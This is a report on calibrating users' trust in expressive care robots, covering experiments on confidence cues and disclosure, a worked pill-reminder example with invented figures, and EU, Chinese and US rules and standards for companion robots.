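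People who saw the hesitation passed an average of 7.0 boxes out of 10, compared with 4.7 for those who saw the screen. The hesitation group tended to read the arm as either confident or not, while most screen users set a threshold, often 90 or 95%. One person in the hesitation group said, "I gave up my decision making capability to the robot's confidence". Yet the two groups' ratings of trust did not differ significantly.

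The drawback of the screen users' caution was that many doubted the robot even when it showed 100% confidence in every box. Only 7 of 18 passed them all, against 12 of 18 in the hesitation group, and several screen users thought the robot must be overconfident. Nobody found out which pills were defective, so the experiment measured how people read the cues but not whether their decisions were right.

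A robot can express uncertainty in numbers or words, but both have drawbacks. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that percentages can improve calibration but many people find them hard to interpret, and that reactions to spoken doubt depend heavily on its phrasing. In *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), a study of self-driving cars that displayed their confidence level to pedestrians, 12 participants said they would trust a car more if it showed uncertainty, while eight said they would trust it less. For a pill reminder, an instruction such as "Please read the label on this one" would probably work better than "I am 83% sure", because it tells the user what to do.

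### Prompting people who check too little or too much

People can stop noticing a reliability display that is always visible. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) therefore tested a cue that appeared only when a person's behaviour suggested overtrust. Participants in the online experiment flew a simulated drone over roads and looked for potholes, either by examining each image themselves or by leaving it to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather but 50% in a storm, when people examining the images themselves were right about 86% of the time.

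The program worked in three steps:

1. At each checkpoint, it recorded whether the participant had left the inspection to the drone.
2. If so, and a person would have been more accurate than the drone in that weather, it marked the choice as over-reliance.
3. It showed a cue if it had marked the current choice and at least one of the previous two.

During the storm, people who received no cue inspected by hand only 22% of the time, hardly more than in good weather, even though their screens showed that the drone had become less reliable. People who were shown the text "This choice might not be a good idea" inspected by hand 63% of the time. Those whose drone had cartoon eyes that reflected its state did so 37% of the time, significantly less than with the text.

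This is a point in favour of plain words over an expressive face, though the text, unlike the eyes, also mentioned the choice people had to make. Accuracy rose from 60% without a cue to 72% with the text, but the differences in accuracy among the groups could be due to chance. A separate measure of how well people told potholes from clear road did improve significantly. Of the 194 people who started, the results cover only the 116 who completed enough inspections.

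Okamura and Yamada define overtrust by comparing the machine with the person. The program would therefore never prompt a man who can't read small print, even if he thought the robot was perfect, because the robot is better than he is at identifying tablets. Users can also read the label as well as listen to the robot, so they don't have to choose between the two. A pill reminder would need a simpler rule, such as prompting users who have checked fewer than half of the past week's doses. The dispenser would have to record those checks, which some people would see as surveillance.

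*Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) proposes a model that uses past cooperation to predict whether a person will rely on the machine, so cues appear only when likely to be useful. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a system that subtracts its estimate of a machine's trustworthiness from its estimate of the user's trust, giving a difference much like the calibration gap. If the difference exceeds a threshold, which designers can set lower for riskier tasks, the system displays a warning and sends an instruction to the language model. A care robot could use that instruction to make its wording plainer.

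Prompts could also help people who check too much. A woman who rings the pharmacist before every dose of a vitamin might benefit from seeing the robot's record. Okamura and Yamada's formulas cover this case, but their experiment did not test it.

For relationships that last months, de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, propose that people and robots build up "relationship equity", a store of goodwill that grows with each pleasant exchange and shrinks with each bad one. A large store cushions the effect of mistakes. The robot should predict when it is about to disappoint its user and act accordingly:

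| | The robot then fails | The robot then succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| It predicted a failure | It has already lowered expectations | It has run itself down for no reason, and trust may sink over time |
| It predicted no failure | It needs to repair trust, for example by apologising | It needs to do nothing |

De Visser and colleagues call lowering users' expectations "trust dampening". The robot can warn that it may do badly, show its past performance, or show the user what a failure looks like. They think people need this most when a machine is new, because expectations tend to be too high then.

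De Visser and colleagues predict, as a proposition for others to test, that teams with plenty of goodwill will rely less on formal agreements, such as rules about who checks whose work. This is worrying for care, because a charming robot that makes conversation all day would build up goodwill quickly, and its user might then stop checking labels even though the robot was no more accurate than before.

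### A plain manner for medicines

A robot could be warm most of the time and plain when a mistake could hurt someone. Before naming a tablet, it would stop making small talk, show a neutral face and use a fixed sentence such as "Eight o'clock: one white tablet, 5 milligrams". It would keep features that help people understand, such as slow speech and waiting for eye contact. A fixed sentence also avoids the risk that a language model's accuracy will change with its tone.

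The evidence for matching a robot's manner to its reliability is indirect. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants agreed more with a warm chatbot's wrong answers than with a neutral one's, and Shi and colleagues' model did better when they told it to be direct about facts and warm about feelings. Dropping a robot's smile should also reduce trust only slightly, since a smile added little trust in the face experiments. But none of these researchers tested a robot that changes its manner partway through a conversation. The change might alert users that the next sentence matters, or it might upset someone with dementia who can't see why the robot has turned cold.

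Plainness can also backfire if the machine heuristic makes a plain robot seem more accurate. In González-Oliveras and colleagues' experiment, the robot always gave its wrong answers in a neutral manner, yet students who had first disagreed still accepted its answer in 34 of 45 cases. People who rated video clips of the neutral manner judged it slightly more certain than uncertain. A plain mode may therefore remove the influence of charm but still leave people too willing to follow the robot.

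### Checks that don't depend on trust

An independent check protects the user even if the measures so far fail to change what she believes or does. For example, the robot names the tablet, she holds the packet up to a scanner, and a separate program compares the barcode with the pharmacy's record. The dispenser stays locked until they match. De Visser and colleagues list ways to verify a system's output among their methods for calibrating trust, because verification reduces how often people act on a wrong instruction.

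The check has to be compulsory, or people who rarely check anything will skip it. It also has to use data other than the robot's own schedule, because a scanner that compares the packet with that schedule will miss any errors in it.

Even a good scanner can't check everything. Loose tablets in a weekly organiser have no barcode, and scanning the right packet doesn't guarantee the right number of tablets. If the scanner breaks, a locked dispenser will make people miss doses, so it needs a fallback such as a pharmacist's phone line. A scanner also can't answer questions such as whether a user can drink grapefruit juice with her tablets, but the robot could pass those to a pharmacist.

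### The pill reminder, redesigned

The table applies the measures one after another to the invented pill reminder, which names the wrong pill 14.6 times a year. The user catches 90% of errors when she checks a dose against the label. The measures' effects are also invented, and fairly generous.

| Design | What the user or scanner does | Wrong pills taken in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Charming robot | She checks 20% of doses | 12.0 |
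| Less expressive robot | She checks 30% | 10.7 |
| Also hedges on half of its errors | She checks every hedged dose and 30% of the others | 6.1 |
| Also prompts her when she checks too little | She checks every hedged dose and 60% of the others | 4.1 |
| Also uses a plain manner for medicines | She checks every hedged dose and 70% of the others | 3.4 |
| Also requires a scan | The scan stops 95% of the remaining errors | 0.2 |

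For the robot that only hedges, the sum is 7.3 × 0.10 for the hedged errors plus 7.3 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.9) for the others.

Adding only the scan to the original charming robot would leave 12.0 × 0.05, or about 0.6 wrong pills a year, compared with 3.4 under the four measures that work through her trust. If she relied on the scan so heavily that she stopped reading labels, the figure would still be only 0.7. But if a quarter of the errors came from a mistake that was also in the scanner's records, about 3.4 a year would get past the scan and her occasional checks, so the advantage depends on keeping the scanner's records separate.

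Hedging can make a careful user less safe. Someone who checks every dose takes about 1.5 wrong pills a year. If the robot starts to hedge and she comes to treat the lack of a hedge as proof that the pill is right, she will check only the hedged doses and take about 8 wrong pills a year. The same habit would still help the charmed user, who would otherwise take 12.

### Testing calibration before sale

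Makers could measure these effects before selling a robot. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to vary how trustworthy a tool is and measure how much people rely on it. To test expressiveness, a maker also needs to vary the robot's manner while keeping its error rate the same. That calls for four versions:

| | Normal error rate | Higher error rate |
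|---|---|---|
| Plain manner | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Expressive manner | Version 3 | Version 4 |

Comparing versions 1 and 3 would show whether the manner alone makes people accept more errors. The versions with more errors would show whether people notice, and whether charm makes them notice more slowly.

The trial should recruit people who will use the robot. For a pill reminder, these include people in their eighties, people with poor eyesight and, with suitable consent, people with mild dementia and their carers. The trial should last at least a month, because people check less as the weeks pass, and it should use harmless dummy tablets that participants handle as if they were real.

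*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that a general trust score can't measure calibration. The maker should therefore ask participants how many of the next 100 announcements they expect to be right, and record how often they check, how often they accept right announcements and how often they accept wrong ones.

González-Oliveras and colleagues' study shows why a robot's maker needs data on both how accurate users think the robot is and how they respond when it is wrong. On a five-point scale, students judged the robot to have been right about 78% of the time, close to the true figure of 75%. Yet they usually gave way to it when it was wrong, because knowing its average accuracy did not tell them which answers to doubt.

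At a 2% error rate, about a third of participants would encounter no errors in a month, so the maker can give every participant one planted wrong announcement near the end of the trial. Planting many would save money but would also teach people to be suspicious, so the results would no longer apply to ordinary users.

The maker should also decide in advance how large an effect is too large. Otherwise it could run a trial too small to detect a dangerous effect, find no significant difference and declare the robot safe. Suppose 40% of people would accept the planted error from the plain robot, and the maker wants to rule out an increase of 10 percentage points with the expressive one. If the manner makes no difference, a trial with one planted error per person would need about 300 people for each version to have an 80% chance of ruling out that increase.

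## Telling users what the robot is and how often it fails

A maker that has measured its robot's error rate can tell users that rate. Ethicists and researchers have mostly asked for two other disclosures, that the user is dealing with a machine and that the machine has no feelings. Both may be worth making, but users can't tell from either one how much to rely on the robot.

Competence trust depends on how often the user thinks the robot gets a task right, and an error rate tells them this directly. Knowing that the robot is a machine doesn't settle the question, because machines range from pocket calculators to toys that rarely understand what they are asked. Knowing that it has no feelings doesn't either, because accuracy doesn't depend on feelings. Even a devoted grandson can hand over the wrong tablet.

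Suppose a robot is right 98% of the time, but one user thinks it is right 99.9% of the time and another thinks 80%. Telling both users the true rate should move their estimates towards 98%. If they instead learn that the robot has no feelings, and each lowers their estimate by two points, the first user ends up at 97.9%, almost exactly right by luck, and the second ends up at 78%, further off than before.

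Telling users what a robot is can still indirectly change how much they trust its competence. A resident who mistakes an android for a nurse, or a user who thinks a robot is accurate because it seems kind, may reconsider after learning what it is. But how much their trust changes would not depend on how often the robot makes errors.

### Telling people that it is a machine

The way a robot is described seems to affect how much people trust it. *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) cites a study by Kopp and colleagues in which people trusted a robot more when its introduction stressed its human-like rather than its machine-like qualities. Behaviour may change less. Hoehl and colleagues (2024) cite research in which adults rated generative AI as less competent but did not rate its content lower, and still followed its advice.

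Learning that people program and control a robot seems to change little about how children see it. Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, describe earlier studies in which children watched someone program a robot and still thought it had feelings and free will, or controlled a robot themselves and still felt companionship. The researchers suggest that children think something can be built by people and still have a mind.

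In *The wizard and I* (2022), 168 children aged 7 to 10 met a NAO robot, and some learned that a person was operating it. Those children thought the robot was less autonomous and less human-like than the other children did, but their trust in it and closeness to it did not differ detectably. With about 84 children in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than 0.4 standard deviations.

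### Telling children that it has no feelings

The 2020 experiment by van Straten and colleagues went further than earlier ones by telling children which human capacities the robot lacked. At six Dutch primary schools, 144 children aged 8 and 9 spent about 12 minutes with NAO, which played a guessing game, told a story and danced. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. She told half the children that NAO could not think for itself, mind losing or like anything, and chatted with the rest about topics such as fairy tales or football. The children then rated the robot on five-point scales.

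| Rating | Ordinary chat | Told what the robot lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| Being with it felt like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 |
| Closeness to the robot | 3.89 | 3.75 |
| Trust in the robot | 4.33 | 3.89 |

Every difference except the one for closeness was statistically significant. Children rated whether they could trust NAO, whether it was honest and trustworthy, and whether it could keep a secret. These four trust statements were about social trust, so the fall in trust doesn't show that a disclosure about feelings affects competence trust. The researchers suggest that some children may have felt the robot had been hiding the facts the experimenter told them.

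The children also saw the robot fail. The experimenter asked them to name a food that NAO's program didn't cover, and the robot couldn't respond properly. When she turned it around, it carried on facing the wrong way and pointed to where the child had been. Both failures showed the robot's limited ability, so even if the questionnaire had measured competence trust, nobody could have told whether the robot's lack of feelings or its visible failures had lowered it.

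In *Transparent robots* (2023), the robot itself told children about its limits. Trust and closeness fell among the 276 children, who were aged 8 to 10. The fall in closeness is compatible with the 2020 result, because the 2020 data are consistent with a fall of up to about 0.4 points, which a larger experiment is more likely to detect.

Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, showed 96 children aged 6 to 9 pictures of four NAO robots that differed only in colour. The experimenter said that one could think but not feel, one had emotions but couldn't think, one could feel only bodily states such as hunger, and one could do none of these things. On a scale from 0 to 3, children rated the thinking robot smartest (2.28, against 1.51 for the emotional one) and the emotional robot nicest (2.45 against 1.94). In another study, different children heard robots give conflicting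 names for unfamiliar objects. From about seven and a half, they sided with the thinking robot over the emotional one more often than chance.

Children could therefore tell competence from kindness, but they also showed a sign of a halo effect. The experimenter described both the emotional robot and the robot with no abilities as unable to understand anything, yet children rated the emotional one 0.72 points smarter. This may be partly reasonable, because she also said the emotional robot knew "what's nice and what's mean". The difference had faded by age nine and a half. So a six-year-old who learns that her robot has no feelings may think it less clever, whether or not it makes mistakes.

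The message could make even younger children trust the robot too little. The Psychologist reports that three-year-olds did not trust a reliably accurate robot unless they believed it had some human-like attributes.

### Whether older adults want a robot that doesn't pretend

Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026) reports on a Singapore study, published in *Innovation in Aging*, of a chatbot called Ami Chat. The study didn't test whether older people would welcome disclosure, although the headline suggests they would. In one session each, 140 people aged 60 to 89 spoke with the same chatbot, whose cartoon avatar was a warm-hearted Singaporean woman. They then rated how human-like it seemed and whether they intended to use such a chatbot. None of them spoke with a version that was more open about being a machine.

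People who found the chatbot more human-like were less keen to use it only after the researchers had adjusted for how close the conversation felt, as Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than 'human'* explains. The adjustment matters a great deal. In an earlier study of 32 people, Sou, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Older Adults' Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents*, reported a coefficient of 1.30 for the quality of the interaction and −0.65 for human-likeness. If these are standardised and the model had no other predictors, human-likeness and interaction quality must have had a correlation of at least 0.66, because otherwise the model would explain more than all of the variation. The plain correlation between human-likeness and intention to use would then be at least:

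−0.65 + 1.30 × 0.66 ≈ +0.21

On those assumptions, people who found the chatbot more human-like were keener on it overall. In an experiment by Rüth, Eifler and colleagues (2026), people were also slightly more willing to use more human-like chatbots. All three studies measured intention to use, which is different from believing the answers are right.

### Pepper in two retirement villages

*Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) reports a field study of whether a robot's displays of emotion deceive older people or make them attached to it. Fourteen people aged 61 to 90 had eight short sessions over four weeks with the robot Pepper, which taught them about the wonders of the ancient and modern worlds. Ten of them had four sessions with an emotive Pepper, which spoke faster and at a higher pitch and moved its arms more when "happy", and four with a neutral one.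 The other four met only the neutral version.

The ten people's ratings of trust and of Pepper's intelligence did not differ significantly between the emotive and neutral versions. This is weak evidence against a halo effect, because the researchers deliberately kept the emotions subtle and only a large difference would be detectable among ten people. The ten perceived Pepper as more of a social being than the four who never saw it show emotion. The researchers had expected such effects to fade with familiarity but found no decline.

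People who were more attached to the robot trusted it more. Average trust was 2.75 out of 5 among the five people with low attachment, 3.25 among the seven with medium attachment and 3.75 among the two with high attachment. The researchers report this as significant (p = 0.03), but their test has the degrees of freedom for 24 ratings, which fits if they counted ten of the 14 people twice. Counting each person once, the published averages and spreads give a p-value of about 0.14. If the link is real, attachment could raise trust, or people could become attached to a robot they already trust.

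At the end, the experimenter explained what emotional deception meant and asked whether Pepper had been deceptive. Three people said yes but found it acceptable, because they thought a robot without emotions would have been too machine-like. Most of the others said they had always seen it as a machine. Because participants answered only after hearing the explanation, their answers are a poor measure of how many people the robot had misled.

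### The dispute over displayed emotion

The roboticists Amanda and Noel Sharkey accept that social robots can reduce isolation, but object that the robots deceive the people they care for. In van Maris and colleagues' summary of their argument, a robot's social behaviour often doesn't match its real capabilities, so users form expectations that it can't meet. In *Ethical Implications of Artificial Expression of Emotion by Social Robots* (2021), van Maris gives the example of someone tripping over a robot whose behaviour had suggested that it was aware of its surroundings.

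The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh compares robots to stage magic, in which the performer and the audience create an illusion together. One of Hille and colleagues' interviewees made a similar point about books and films. But theatre audiences know they are watching a show, while a care home resident with dementia may not. The comparison therefore works best for users who already know what the robot is, and Hille and colleagues want staff to explain this to everyone.

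The philosopher John Danaher argues that a robot which consistently behaves as if it had a feeling isn't deceiving anyone about it, because behaviour is also our main evidence of what other people feel. He is more worried about robots that hide abilities they have, such as one that turns its eyes away while its camera keeps recording. A critic can answer that today's care robots don't behave consistently enough for this argument to cover them, since it would exclude a robot that looks worried when its owner falls but doesn't call for help.

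Andreas Matthias allows some deception in health care, but only under conditions meant to protect the patient's interests, autonomy and trust. Deception can help patients, as placebos do, but it is easier to justify if the benefit depends on it. Van Straten and colleagues' results suggest that much of the benefit may not depend on deception. Children who had just heard that NAO felt nothing still rated their closeness to it at 3.75 out of 5.

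Most of this dispute is about attachment and social trust. A woman who thinks her robot doll loves her may read labels more carefully than a man who regards his robot as a machine. Deciding whether a robot's smile is deceptive would not correct either person's estimate of how often the robot makes mistakes.

The arguments for letting a robot display emotion also don't extend to displays of competence. If a robot should be judged by its behaviour, one that sounds sure about tablets but is often wrong fails. It also fails Matthias's conditions, because a patient who wrongly believes the robot is accurate loses the reason to check. A maker could therefore accept every argument for letting a robot look fond of its owner and still have a duty to tell the owner how often it names the wrong pill.

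### Telling people how often it fails

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends showing people who overtrust a robot the conditions in which it may fail, and showing people who undertrust it what it can do. It also proposes structured first sessions, in which users experience the robot's limits before using it unsupervised. For example, the installer of a pill-reminder robot could have it name the wrong tablet while the new owner holds the right packet.

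People often act the same way even when they know how reliable a machine is, as did the drone operators in Okamura and Yamada's study and the students in González-Oliveras and colleagues' study. At most, people can use an average failure rate to judge how much checking is worthwhile.

A notice about how often a robot fails should include an instruction for the user and cover one task at a time, since a robot can be excellent at appointments and poor at medicines. The wording probably matters too. "Right 98% of the time" and "wrong about 15 times a year" could describe the same hypothetical pill reminder, but the second is more likely to make someone check the packet.

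The notice then has to compete with experience. Suppose a user gives it the same weight as watching the robot announce 50 doses and make one error. If the next four weeks' 56 doses all seem right, her estimate of the error rate falls from 2% to:

1 ÷ (50 + 56) ≈ 0.9%

This is less than half the true rate. If the notice explained that the maker had found 200 errors in 10,000 test doses, and she gave that evidence its full weight, her estimate would barely change. People may give it less weight, since participants in Ullrich and colleagues' study relied more on their own experience than on other owners' reports.

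Even errors that people feel on their own skin can quickly lose their influence, as happened with the robot that wiped shaving cream off younger adults' legs. Wald and colleagues suggest that people may have thought its mistakes less severe than the feeding robot's. Still, a leaflet is less vivid than a mishap with a bathing robot, so a maker shouldn't assume that reading it once will have a lasting effect. It would be sensible to repeat the notice after the first month, since many users will have seen no errors by then.

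### People who forget or cannot follow a notice

The evidence is weakest for people with memory problems. Van Maris and colleagues excluded two people who scored below 15 out of 30 on a test of memory and thinking. They cite an earlier study by Klamer and Allouch in which people with mild cognitive impairment rated a robot higher on nearly every measure than van Maris's participants did, although the robot and the tasks were different. In the Ami Chat research, the people keenest to use the chatbot tended to be in poorer health, which the researchers linked mainly to low life satisfaction and difficulty concentrating. The people most drawn to a companion could therefore also have the most trouble remembering a warning about it.

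A robot's appearance can remind a resident that it is a machine each time she looks at it, even if she forgets being told. Hille and colleagues suggest binding international guidelines to keep robots and humans visually distinct. Appearance can't convey an error rate of 2%, however. If the resident can't remember that number, someone has to tell the relative or nurse who fills the dispenser, and the robot has to give the resident an instruction she can use, such as "please show me the packet", with every dose.

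## Laws and standards for expressive care robots

None of the laws and standards below requires makers to show that users' trust in a robot roughly matches its accuracy. Regulators in the European Union, China and the United States have recently written rules that apply to expressive robots, but these mainly concern deception, emotional dependence and suicide. Accuracy matters much more under the law when a robot counts as a medical device.

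As a test case, suppose the maker of the invented pill reminder sells it to people who live alone. It smiles on a screen, names the tablets that are due, chats through a language model, stores earlier conversations and uses a camera to estimate its owner's mood. As before, it names the wrong pill 2 times in 100.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the strictest rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These are the main dates for a care robot:

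| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's bans, including the one on exploiting vulnerable people |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules that cover software |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for AI that recognises emotions |
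| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices |

The ban covers AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, even if the maker did not intend this. A robot that exploited its owner's dementia to sell her useless supplements could well violate the ban.

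The smiling pill reminder is a harder case because a regulator would have to show that the robot exploited the owner's age or disability, and that this, rather than ordinary habit, made her stop checking labels. The experiments have found that a smile has at most small effects, so the causal link would be difficult to prove. Living alone is probably not enough to count as a vulnerability under the ban.

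The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the duty to disclose AI should help people avoid overreliance and "calibrate their trust". They list humanoid robots and robotic companion pets among the systems this duty covers. However, makers have to tell people only that they are interacting with AI, not how often it is wrong.

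A machine that only plays recorded messages at fixed times may not count as AI, and so may not need a notice. A maker can also omit the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are interacting with AI. When a notice is required, it must suit the older people, children or people with disabilities whom the robot is likely to meet. The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission (2026) approved their content in July and planned to adopt them formally once every translation was ready.

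The AI Act regulates robots that read emotions more closely than robots that display them. It bans systems that infer emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A care home is a workplace, so a robot there that inferred nurses' emotions from their faces or voices could break the law. Elsewhere, an organisation that uses such a system must tell the people exposed to it. This duty applies to professional users, so it may not bind anyone when a woman buys the robot for her own home, although EU data protection law would still require whoever processes her data to inform her.

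From December 2027, the AI Act will generally classify emotion recognition as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records and state each system's accuracy in its instructions. They must also design each system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output. This is the closest the Act comes to a rule on overtrust, but it doesn't require evidence that overseers do stay aware, and a person living alone has no one to oversee the system.

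If a care robot's pill reminder is not a medical device, the robot could fall under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules because it guesses at users' moods, but not because it makes errors about their tablets. The Act would also require accuracy figures to go to "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI privately, so the owner would have no clear right to see them.

### When a reminder becomes a medical device

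The Medical Devices Regulation, which has applied since 2021, covers a product based on the purpose its maker claims for it, including in advertising. A robot that only reads out a pharmacist's schedule is probably not a medical device. A robot whose maker intends it to answer questions such as whether to take a second sleeping tablet probably is, because people would use the answer to make treatment decisions. Such software usually falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale.

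A maker of a medical device must reduce the risk that lay users will misinterpret its results. Where appropriate, it must also give them a way to check that the device is working properly, and the barcode scanner described earlier could serve this purpose. The regulation requires makers to warn patients of likely risks, and it bans names, pictures or other signs that mislead patients about a device's performance. A regulator might apply the ban to a brochure showing a smiling robot beside the words "never gets it wrong", but it would be much harder to apply it to the smile alone.

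Medical devices that need an independent assessment will also have to meet the AI Act's high-risk rules from August 2028. The Digital Omnibus lets the Commission waive requirements that medical-device law already covers equally well. It also exempts device models on sale before the deadline unless their design changes significantly. A company could launch the reminder in July 2028 and keep selling it for years, though replacing its language model might count as a significant change.

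If medical-device law doesn't cover the reminder, the maker must still assess its risks under the EU's general product safety rules, with attention to older and disabled users. A reminder that names the wrong pill about 15 times a year might fail that assessment even without an expressive face.

### Machines that use facial expressions

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is unusual in covering how machines interact with people. Where relevant, makers must adapt autonomous, self-learning machines to respond to people appropriately, including through words, gestures and facial expressions, and to communicate what they plan to do in a way people understand. This favours expressions that convey information, such as a robot looking towards where it is about to move.

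The rule may not apply to the pill reminder, because the regulation excludes many household appliances and computing products that fall under electrical or radio equipment law. The rule is more relevant to a robot that lifts people or moves around a home.

The Digital Omnibus also changed how AI in machinery is regulated. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an analysis of the amendments, explains that the Commission must copy the high-risk requirements into machinery law by August 2028, and that only a few articles of the AI Act will still apply directly. Read literally, this would exempt some high-risk machines from the duty to disclose that they use AI, because the Commission does not have to copy that duty. Chat software in the same robot might still have to comply.

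EU makers also face liability after an accident. New product liability rules are due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. Under these rules, courts must consider a product's presentation and the needs of its intended users when deciding how much safety people were entitled to expect. An injured user could argue that a reassuring voice was part of the presentation. This gives makers a reason to study overtrust, but users can sue only after they have been harmed.

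### China

China has written rules specifically for AI that behaves like a companion. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the first draft, released in December 2025, responded to fears about addiction and other psychological harm. In April 2026, five government agencies issued the final measures, which took effect on 15 July. The measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

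The measures exclude customer service, factual question-answering and similar services without such interaction. They would therefore probably not cover a plain pill reminder, but probably would cover one that asks about its owner's grandchildren and comforts her when she is sad. Han Kun Law Offices (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, notes that an elder-care robot with a realistic face could fall under several sets of rules. Such a robot may also need an expert ethics review because it affects people's emotions.

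Providers in China may not flatter users excessively to make them emotionally dependent, or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions. They must make clear that users are talking to AI, and remind them to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. A robot used only for short conversations would never have to give this reminder.

The protections for minors are the strictest. Providers may not offer them virtual relatives or partners, and need a guardian's consent to provide any other human-like service to children under 14. They must also provide a minors' mode with time limits and parental controls.

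China's final measures require providers to give older users guidance on healthy use, display safety risks prominently and respond promptly to requests for help. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that the draft would also have banned services that simulate family relationships for older people. The final measures contain no such ban, so a doll that acts as a grandchild to an 80-year-old could be lawful, although the same doll could not act as a virtual grandparent to an eight-year-old.

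This treats older users as adults who can choose a pretend relative, which seems right for most of them. But age is a poor guide to vulnerability. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the measures for relying on a single criterion and proposes also considering people's mental state. That would help a 58-year-old with early dementia, whom a rule based on old age could miss.

Before launching a service, a provider must assess its safety and send a report to the provincial internet regulator. It must repeat this after major technical changes, or when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. The assessment covers safety measures, training data, emergencies, complaints and the protection of older people. Providers must also find and correct systematic errors promptly, which could include a recurring mistake in medicine schedules. The measures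 do not set an error rate or require providers to compare a service's error rate with what users believe it to be.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives the largest fine under China's rules as about US$30,000, for violations that harm people's life or health. Regulators can also stop a service, which would probably worry a large company more than the fine. In the EU, failing to disclose that a system is AI can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

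### The United States

The United States has no federal law specifically for companion robots, but some states regulate companion chatbots. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition does not require a phone or a website, so a robot could qualify.

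The law excludes stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. The hypothetical pill reminder would probably not qualify, because it remembers its owner's stories and comforts her. A maker might still argue that a kitchen robot is not a "chatbot platform", the law's term for the service an operator provides.

If SB 243 applies, the maker must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and publish it. The maker has to tell users that the robot is not human only if a reasonable person could be misled, which is unlikely with a plastic tabletop robot. If the maker knows a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are interacting with AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. The law has no special rules for older people. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

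New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers AI companions that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A robot that works like ElliQ and starts conversations about its owner's feelings could meet all three conditions. Its operator would then need a suicide-prevention procedure and would have to tell users that the companion is not human. This disclosure would be required at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and every three hours if the conversation continues.

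Neither law covers mistakes about medicines. The Food and Drug Administration generally does not enforce medical-device rules against software that only reminds patients to follow a set medication schedule, but it could regulate software that recommends a dose much more strictly. People could also bring claims under ordinary liability law. Han Kun describes a Florida case in which a federal court let product liability claims about an AI companion app proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design. A robot's manner is part of its design, so a similar claim about overtrust is conceivable.

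### Voluntary standards

Technical standards could cover what these laws leave out. Experts write them for bodies such as IEEE, an engineering association, and ISO and IEC, which publish international standards. Companies can ignore them unless a law, contract or buyer requires them.

| Standard | What it asks for | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| BS 8611 | Identify and reduce ethical hazards, including deception and needless human-likeness | No, it is British guidance |
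| IEEE 7001 | Measure a system's transparency for each group of people who need to understand it | No |
| IEEE 7014 | Consider ethics throughout the design and use of systems that recognise or simulate emotion | No |
| ISO 13482 | Reduce the physical risks of personal care and service robots | No, though it can help a maker show that it complies with machinery law |
| IEC 63310 | Meet functional performance criteria for robots that support older people in connected homes | No |

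BS 8611 deals most directly with expressive design. Zhong and colleagues quote its 2016 edition, which advises designers to avoid "unnecessary anthropomorphization" and to make clear that a robot is a machine. They also point out that it is hard to decide which human-like features are necessary. A smile may be necessary if it keeps a lonely man using his reminder, but not if it only accompanies a dose.

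IEEE 7014 covers robots that simulate feelings as well as systems that detect them, so it applies to a robot's smile, which the AI Act largely leaves unregulated. Following the standard should lead a maker to consider what users will infer from a display of concern. However, it is a standard for ethical practice and does not limit how many of a robot's wrong answers users may accept.

IEEE 7001 is easier to test against because it grades transparency from 0 to 5. For users, level 1 means information about how the system behaves, and level 3 means the user can ask why it just did something. A pill reminder could reach level 3 by answering, "Because your schedule lists this tablet at eight o'clock." That explanation would be accurate even if the schedule listed the wrong tablet.

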